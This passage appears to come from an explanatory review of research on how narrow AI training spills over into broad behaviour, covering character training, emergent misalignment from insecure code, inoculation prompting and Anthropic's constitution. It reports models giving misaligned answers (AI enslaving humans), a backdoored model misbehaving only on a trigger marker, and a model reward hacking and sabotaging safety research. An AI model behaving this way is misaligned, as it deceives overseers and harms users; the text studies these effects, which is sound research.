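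In a larger set of 57 sessions, the change was present at the first measurement and did not grow afterwards, whereas an instruction's effect fades gradually. Among newer models added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed most, by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly changed, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell between them. The size of the effect is uncertain, because five AI judges disagreed even about its direction in the larger set. Whether the change is a failure also depends on what the training was meant to produce, since a developer might be happy for its model to name a favourite language.

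### Sarcasm and misalignment

*Side Effects of Character Training* makes the most direct comparison of spillover, using the 11 characters from *Open Character Training*. It scored Qwen 2.5 7B on all 11 after training on each one, and again with each one in a system prompt. The models answered moral dilemmas and judged one another's answers, together with three larger models. The researchers converted the results to Elo points, the scale used in chess.

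Training raised the intended trait by 156 points on average. Prompts were less consistent. They worked well for humour and sarcasm, but a prompt to be mathematical lowered that trait by 26 points, whereas training raised it by 223.

Training for sarcasm also raised the model's misalignment score by 140 points, more than the 115 points from training it to be misaligned. The sarcastic prompt had no such effect, because the judges treated the resulting answers as an obvious performance. Training the model on any character other than goodness, even the loving one, lowered its goodness score, while several prompts raised it.

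These results don't show that prompts are safer in general. The study describes the side effects of prompts as somewhat stronger overall, and the sarcasm result comes from one small model. Some of the judges were also misaligned models, whose judgments about misalignment may be unreliable.

### Insecure code and answers to unrelated questions

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found a more alarming kind of spillover. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw but doesn't mention the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

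They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o judged about 20% of the answers to be misaligned. In these, the model argued that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers had picked the eight questions to give misalignment a chance to show. On a broader set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

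Their controls narrowed down the cause:

- A model trained on secure code for the same requests gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions, so training on code was not enough.
- Another model learned from the same insecure code, but the user now asked for it, for instance for a class on computer security. This model showed almost no misalignment, so the flawed code alone was not responsible.
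- A model trained to accept harmful requests became more willing to help with them but answered the open questions much more normally.
- A further model saw insecure code only when the request contained a particular marker. It gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and almost never without it.

The last result shows that testers could have examined that model at length without finding the fault. The controls also make this much stronger evidence of trained spillover than CrowdStrike's report that political words made DeepSeek's code less secure, because that report lacked the right comparison phrases.

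The leading explanation is that the model learns what sort of character would write such code. Someone who quietly gives a beginner unsafe code is careless or malicious, and a model can fit the examples by becoming more like that person in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers supported this account by finding an internal pattern associated with villainous characters that became more active after the training. Turning it up produced misaligned answers, and turning it down reduced them. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's original behaviour.

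*Side Effects of Character Training* cites a hypothesis from Soligo and colleagues that training doesn't produce an otherwise decent model that writes bad code because the general change is easier to learn. One adjustment would make a model malicious everywhere, but to be malicious only in code, it would also have to learn to behave normally elsewhere.

### Inoculation prompting

If the model draws conclusions about its character from the training examples, a developer can try to give it a different reason for the behaviour. *Inoculation prompting* does this by instructing the model to produce the unwanted behaviour during training and removing that instruction afterwards.

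In a harmless example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with a system prompt saying that it always speaks Spanish. When they removed the prompt after training, the model still wrote in capitals but mostly in English. The prompt had already made Spanish answers likely, so training did little to make Spanish part of the model's general behaviour. Researchers can get a similar effect with Anthropic's persona vectors by adding the direction for an unwanted trait during training and removing it afterwards.

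The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment when the training prompt described the assistant as malicious. The security-class control probably worked for the same reason, because the user's request explained the insecure code.

Anthropic's researchers tested inoculation in reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then became misaligned in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety research. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. Measuring only the cheating would have missed this effect.

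The method has two drawbacks. The developer has to know which behaviour to name, and the model can still produce that behaviour, so a later prompt that resembles the training instruction may bring it back. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar with goblins, which appeared mostly under the distinctive prompt used in training.

### Anthropic's argument for judgement

These experiments bear on Anthropic's choice, in *Claude's Constitution*, to cultivate good values and judgement. Askell and colleagues give two main reasons for this, besides the failure of rules in unforeseen situations. They consider Claude capable enough to be treated like an experienced professional, who doesn't work from a checklist. They also think that judgement, with a few well-explained rules, generalises better than unexplained constraints, because even narrow training can change a model's idea of what it is.

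The constitution concedes that rules are harder to argue around and make most sense when an error would be very harmful. It therefore keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties.

There is now strong evidence that narrow training has broad effects. The security class result supports a more specific part of the argument, because the model learned something different from identical code when the examples included a legitimate reason for it. Askell and colleagues hope to achieve roughly the same thing by explaining their rules. The comparison is limited because insecure code is harmful, while a rule such as always recommending professional help is at worst unhelpful. The sarcasm result suggests that training on a mild trait can also have bad effects more broadly, but it comes from a single small model.

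Training a model in good values can have side effects. Training in the loving character lowered the model's score for goodness, even though the character was a broad value expressed in general statements, the kind the constitution recommends.

The comparison with a professional depends on the model keeping its character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues saw models leave their usual character in conversations with distressed people, which call for judgement more than most. The three models were not Claude and had not been trained on its constitution, so the finding shows a risk to check for in Claude. Checking can be hard. A program can count the words in a reply, but Nepal and colleagues needed human coders and validated AI annotators to establish that their career adviser almost never challenged anyone.

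None of these experiments tests the central claim directly. A researcher could do so by training two copies of a model to follow the same rule, explaining the reasons for it to only one, until both obeyed equally well in ordinary cases. The researcher would then compare them in long conversations, in cases where following the rule defeats its purpose, and on questions where the rule is irrelevant.
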